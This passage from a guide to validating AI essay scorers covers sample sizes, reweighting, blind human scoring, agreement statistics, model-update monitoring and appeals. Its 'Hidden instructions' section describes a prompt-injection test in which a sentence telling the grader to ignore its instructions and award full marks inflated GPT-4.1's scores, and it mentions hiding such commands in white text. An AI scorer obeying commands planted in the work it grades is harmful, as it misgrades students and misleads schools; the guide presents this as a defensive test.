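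A loose definition of success can also mislead researchers about their own results. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on about 1,500 Estonian trial-exam essays in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. They conclude that the models' scores always stayed within the range of the human scores, but in their table between 36% and 68% of total scores did, depending on the model and year group.

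The protocol should name each statistic, the human score used for each, how many questions must pass, and how blank answers are treated. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) collects published pass marks for several of these statistics. Schools should be wary of borrowing pass marks from other fields. For example, *L2-Bench* (2026) sets targets of 0.60 for kappa and 80% for recall, but its scorer judges how well AI systems handle language-teaching tasks. A trained human rater might not reach 80% recall on an essay score that is rarely given.

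### Step 4: Draw local answers that the AI scorer has not seen

The gap between a model's scores and human scores can vary between year groups in the same country. In the Estonian study, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored ninth-graders 1.71 points above the human average and twelfth-graders 4.68 points above it, on a 27-point scale. Corsi and colleagues found similar variation between universities. Prompted models may not need scored answers for training, but Lorié and Dadey point out that programmes still need scored answers from actual test takers to check the models.

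Test answers are "not seen" if nobody used them to train the model, write the prompt, choose the examples or adjust the scores. A school that wants to compare several prompts should do so on a separate batch of answers, and use the test answers only after it has chosen a prompt. Published essays are a poor choice because a language model's training text may have included them and their scores.

The sample size depends on the rarest score that matters. To estimate how often the AI matches the human at that score (its recall):

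answers needed at that score = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here *p* is the expected recall. Setting it to 0.5 is cautious because that gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the school needs 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96 answers at that score. If only 5% of students earn that score, a random sample needs about 1,920 answers to include those 96.

| Margin of error for recall | Answers needed at that score | Random answers if 10% earn it | Random answers if 5% earn it |
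|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 960 | 1,920 |
| ±15 points | 43 | 430 | 860 |
| ±20 points | 24 | 240 | 480 |

Two raters who both score 1,920 essays, at five minutes per essay, would need 320 hours in total. Few schools have that much time for scoring, so it makes sense to look for the rare answers.

### Sampling more of the rare scores

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses an example from software to show how a random sample can contain too few rare cases. If 2% of items have a clear defect, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. The remedy is to divide the items into groups and sample more from those where rare cases are more likely.

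A school doesn't know which essays deserve a 3 until someone has scored them, but students' earlier marks are a good guide. Suppose 5% of students earn a 3, and the tenth of students with the best earlier marks write 70% of those essays. About 35% of that group's essays then deserve a 3, so 275 of them would supply the 96. The school still needs some essays from everyone else, because otherwise its recall figure would cover only students whom teachers already expected to do well.

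A school can also choose essays by the AI's own score, as Walsh and Ivan did for their robustness tests, taking up to two answers from each of ten score bands for every question. But a school that wants to measure recall needs to sample from every band. In Table A, the AI gave a 3 to only 8 of the 20 essays that the human scored 3. If the school sampled only essays with an AI score of 3, it would miss the other 12, and recall would appear to be 100%.

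The protocol should use earlier marks only to choose the essays, and raters should then score them afresh. If an earlier mark was too generous, reusing it would make the AI look harsher than it is.

Adding extra essays with rare scores to a sample distorts the overall statistics, because the sample no longer matches the school's mix of scores. This would happen if a developer drew 50 essays at each human score from a large population like the one in Table A, even if the AI behaved exactly as before.

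| | Random sample (Table A) | 50 essays at each score | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 66.5% | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| QWK | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Recall at score 3 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

QWK rises because the scores are more spread out, even though the AI now matches the human less often. A vendor could raise its reported QWK this way without improving the scorer.

To undo the distortion, each essay gets a weight:

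weight = the group's share of all answers / the group's share of the sample

In this example, scores of 0 and 3 each make up 10% of the population but 25% of the sample, so an essay with either score counts as 0.4. An essay scored 1 or 2 counts as 1.6. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also weights each group's average by its share of the whole. The school has to reweight the cross-table before calculating QWK, because averaging separate QWKs from each group gives a different answer. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) works out how to do this for weighted kappa, using samples from Italy's national research assessments.

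### Step 5: Have at least two people score every answer blind

Two raters should score each answer so that the school can estimate how large human errors are. They should not see the AI's score, each other's scores or the student's name. ETS advises that the raters have similar experience and training to the people who normally do the scoring. If the school's two best markers do the trial, their agreement will be a poor guide to ordinary marking.

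The school should assign the answers to raters at random, record who scored each one, and keep both original scores even if a third person settles a disagreement. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, a third reader steps in when two scores differ by more than 30%. This happened for 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. At those rates, a trial of 300 essays would need about 16 to 26 third readings.

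A validation protocol should compare how often each rater gives each score, as well as measure how closely the raters agree. Wood and colleagues quote a warning that two raters can agree closely because both avoid the ends of the scale. Comparing the score frequencies would expose this.

### Why unchanged scores are weak evidence

Some vendors report how often teachers accept the AI's scores, a kind of evidence that is easier to collect. The AACSB article, written by staff of the company that sells the scorer, reports that faculty at 13 institutions left about 90% to 92% of scores unchanged, across 7,406 responses for each criterion. The company presents this as validation of its earlier comparison with human raters.

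But the faculty could see the AI's score before they decided, and the company lets each programme choose how much to review. Some programmes review every response and others only a selection. The published figures can't rule out that faculty read only one score in five and changed 40% of those, which would still leave 92% of all scores unchanged.

Teachers may also accept scores that they should reject. EducationHQ reports an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand when they believed it came from an AI rather than another teacher. According to PsyPost, the researchers assigned the AI and teacher labels at random and made the grades wrong on purpose. The experiment shows that teachers' acceptance of a score is poor evidence of its accuracy, but it doesn't show that the company's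 scores are inaccurate.

The changes that teachers do make are more useful. In the company's data, 81% of the 719 changes to the ambiguous criterion raised the score, which suggests that the AI was too harsh on it. A school can also hide the AI's score from teachers for a random tenth of answers, or plant a few scores it knows are wrong and count how many of them teachers correct.

### Step 6: Analyse the results and publish a minimum report

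The next table lists what a school or vendor should publish and applies the list to Table A. The comparison needs a second human rater, so suppose one scored the same 200 essays and gave each score as often as the first rater did. Suppose also that the two raters agreed on 125 essays, differed by one point on 74, and differed by two points on the remaining one. Their scores then correlate at 0.70.

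| What to publish | Pass mark | Source of pass mark | Table A, with 95% interval | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-table | None | – | Already printed | Same format |
| Exact agreement | At most 5.125 points below two humans | Wood and colleagues | 66.5% (60% to 73%) | 62.5% |
| QWK | At least 0.70, and at most 0.10 below two humans | 2012 framework | 0.72 (0.65 to 0.78) | 0.70 |
| SMD | −0.15 to 0.15 | 2012 framework | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) | 0 |
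| Spread ratio (human ÷ AI standard deviation) | 0.67 to 1.50 | Wood and colleagues | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.22) | 1.00 |
| Recall at each score | At most 10 points below a second human | Proposal | Score 3: 40% (22% to 61%) | Score 3: 55% |
| PRMSE | At least 0.70 | ETS | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.78, or wider) | 0.57 |
| Errors at each pass mark | Neither kind more common than between two humans | Proposal | At score 3: 12 missed, 5 wrongly admitted; 8.5% of essays (5% to 13%) | 9 missed, 9 wrongly admitted |
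| SMD for each group | At most 0.10 in either direction | Stricter of two values given by ETS | No group data | – |
| Simple baselines | AI clearly better than both | Proposal | Always scoring 1: 40% exact agreement, QWK of 0 | – |

The second baseline is a program that scores by length alone, so it requires the text of the essays. Each result also needs an interval, because a figure from 200 essays could easily differ for another 200. The simplest general method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 200 essays at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the scores for an essay must stay together, and if students wrote several answers each, the computer should draw students instead of answers. The intervals in the table use standard formulas, and the one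 for PRMSE allows only for uncertainty in the correlation between the two humans.

Two of the published thresholds are easy to pass. An AI scorer can meet the spread-ratio threshold even if its scores are only two-thirds as spread out as the human scores, which is already severe compression. The exact-agreement threshold is useful mainly as a check on QWK, which can be high even when one-point errors are frequent.

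A protocol should report errors at the pass mark separately, because adjusting a scorer's average may not remove them. *LLM Judges as Raters* applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to the Brazilian essays. With the harshest of the cheaper models, 56% of essays passed on the human score but failed on the AI score. Correcting the model's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then failed on the human score and passed on the AI score. If the human scores were right, about a quarter of students would still have got the wrong result.

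### Extra tests for language models

Language models can fail in ways that an ordinary sample of answers won't reveal, so the school should also change the conditions and score again.

A validation protocol should include repeated runs on the same essays. *iRULER* (2026) scored each essay five times and treated the runs as five raters. A school can do the same with 50 essays and should report how many scores changed and how many crossed a pass mark. Repeated runs measure stability, not accuracy. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one or two runs were enough to get a consistent score from every model. If the AI is the only scorer, any change in a score should count as a failure, in line with Lorié and Dadey's rule that identical answers get identical scores.

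**Reworded prompts.** Someone who hasn't seen the results rewrites the instructions two or three times without changing their meaning, and the AI scores the same essays with each version. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* used this design with two prompt templates. The effect of rewording is hard to predict. When *LLM Judges as Raters* reworded its rubrics, the models' order from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. When GPT-4.1 was told not to be lenient with the Estonian twelfth-graders, its average score fell only from 4.68 points above the human average to 4.27 above. A reasonable proposal is that no rewording should move the average score by more than 0.15 standard deviations, the usual limit for the standardized mean difference (SMD).

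The protocol should test how the AI scores padded and off-topic answers. The school takes about 50 real answers and makes three altered copies of each: one with a paragraph repeated, one with impressive but empty sentences added, and one submitted to the wrong question. Human raters should score the copies too, because some padding makes an answer worse. The school then checks whether the AI's score rises when the human score doesn't.

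**Hidden instructions.** A student can write a command to the AI inside an essay. Karjus and colleagues added one sentence to 100 ninth-grade essays, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and award the maximum. GPT-4.1 then scored every essay higher, by an average of 6.43 points out of 27 and by as much as 16. The prompt had no protection against such commands, and newer models may resist them better, but any school can run this test. The test should include commands that a teacher wouldn't notice, such as white letters on a white page. Even if no command works in 100 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%, so the school should also screen answers for commands.

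### Step 7: Decide

In Table A, the AI finds only 8 of the 20 top essays, even though its scores pass the 2012 thresholds and the two marks from Wood and colleagues. The scores miss ETS's mark for PRMSE by 0.01, which is well within the margin of error, and they do better on that measure than a single human rater would. Most vendors would call the results on these measures a success.

The second human also misses nine of the 20 essays that the first rater scored 3. Some of those 3s were probably generous, so no scorer could be expected to match them all. The difference in the total number of 3s is more important. The second human adds nine other essays, which keeps the total at 20, while the AI misses 12 and adds five. Using the AI alone would reduce the advanced course from 20 students to 13.

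With only 20 top essays, the gap between 40% and 55% could be due to chance, so the school can't tell whether the AI is worse than a second human at the top of the scale or just as good. The sensible decision is to withhold approval for this use and collect more top essays, as in Step 4.

Meanwhile, the school could use the AI as a filter. The AI gave all 20 of the top essays a 2 or a 3, so teachers could read only the 95 essays with those scores and choose the students themselves, which would more than halve their reading. Although the AI missed none of these 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 16%, so teachers should also read a few of the essays it scored lower.

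One workable rule is to require the measured value to meet its threshold in every row, but to require the whole interval to meet it only for group differences and errors at pass marks, where a mistake harms particular students. If the interval for either of these crosses its threshold, the school collects more data or chooses a less risky use. Requiring the whole interval to pass in every row would be too strict. For example, Table A's QWK is 0.716, and the school would need about 3,200 essays to show that the true value is above 0.70.

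People also have to read the questions and some of the essays. In one of ETS's worked cases, average AI and human scores for one racial or ethnic group differed by 0.145 standard deviations on one question and 0.12 on another, both under 0.15. ETS dropped the first question because its wording looked troublesome, the group was large and many members' results would have changed. It kept the second because the group was small and a review found nothing wrong with the question.

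### Step 8: Monitor the scores and hear appeals

Updating the model behind an AI scorer can change its scores sharply. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, lowered the average by 133 points out of 1,000, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. A school that scored autumn essays with Sonnet 4.5 and spring essays with Sonnet 4.6 would have seen a large drop in scores even if its students' writing had not changed.

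To catch such shifts, the school keeps a fixed set of essays and scores them again on a schedule and before any update. In the same study, 20 essays were enough to give a good chance of detecting four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift:

essays needed = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the changes / shift)²

If individual scores on a 0–3 scale typically change by 0.5 points between versions, detecting an average shift of 0.2 takes 7.84 × (0.5 / 0.2)² = 49 essays. Comparing the two versions' average scores on the same essays works better than tracking QWK, which doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient. With 20 essays, a QWK check had only a 77% chance of catching the 133-point drop.

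A fixed set of answers can't show whether students have changed how they write or learned to trick the AI. To detect these changes, the school needs people to score a new random sample of answers blind each term. A sample of fifty would give the SMD a margin of error of about 0.20, which is small enough to detect a serious problem.

In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary students questioned AI scores when friendly comments came with a low grade, and teachers often had to explain the mismatch. A student who appeals an AI score should get a new score from a person who hasn't seen the AI's score or comments. If the appeal uncovers a fault that may affect other answers, such as missing text, the school should rescore all of those answers too.

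The success rate of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy. Two human raters score each essay in Estonia's upper secondary exam, yet 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024 raised the score. Students appeal when they expect to gain, so appealed essays are not typical, and nobody appeals a score that is too high. A low number of appeals is just as hard to interpret, because students may not know that they can appeal or that an AI scored their work. The school should tell them about both.

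### How much testing each use needs

Running the full protocol for feedback on a homework draft would waste teachers' time. The sample sizes in the next table are proposals based on how often a good scorer failed at each size in Yandi's simulation.

| | Feedback on drafts | Human and AI share the scoring | AI gives the only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local answers with two blind human scores | 50 to 100 | 300 | 1,000, including about 100 at each score that affects a decision |
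| Pass marks | Warnings only | Strict for pass-mark errors and group differences | Strict throughout, with an outside reviewer |
| Tests for language models | Padding, off-topic answers, hidden instructions | All | All, repeated for every new version |
| Human scoring after approval | Teacher reads drafts as usual | Every answer already has a human score | Random sample all year, plus all unusual answers |
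| Who runs the main study | One school | A group of schools or a vendor | An examination authority, or a vendor with outside checks |

For feedback, the school should spend less time on agreement and more on whether the comments are correct and whether students' next drafts improve.

When humans and AI share the scoring, ETS prefers to average their scores if the evidence for the AI is strong, because the combination is more reliable. If the evidence is less clear, it suggests using the AI only to flag human scores for review. Even this requires a reasonably accurate AI scorer, since a poor one would flag good human scores and miss bad ones. In one of ETS's cases, when the human and AI scores differed by more than one point, a second human scored the work and the student received the average of all three scores.

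For sole scoring, but not for other uses, ETS requires a tested system for detecting unusual answers, like the one in Texas, because no person will be there to notice them. A system that passes every test still can't be the sole scorer where that is banned, as it is in England.

### What a school can do, and what others must supply

One school can define the use, review the rubric, run the hidden-instruction test, keep a fixed set of essays and handle appeals. It can also have two teachers each score the same 100 local answers, which takes about 17 hours in total at five minutes an answer. A spreadsheet is enough for the cross-table, exact agreement, SMD, recall and the simple baselines.

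The vendor or authority has to supply PRMSE, recall at rare scores, and results for each student group, because these require large samples. It should publish the full cross-tables so that anyone can recalculate the statistics, and state which answers it used for training, for adjusting the prompt and for testing. Because it also controls the version of the AI, the contract should require notice before any change and time for schools to rescore their fixed set of essays.

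Schools can gather some of the missing evidence by working together. If 20 schools with similar students use the same question and rubric, and each scores 96 randomly chosen answers, they will have the 1,920 needed to measure recall for a score that 5% of students earn. Each school would need only 16 hours of marking. The schools should compare their results before pooling them, since a scorer that is accurate on average could still be too harsh in one of them.
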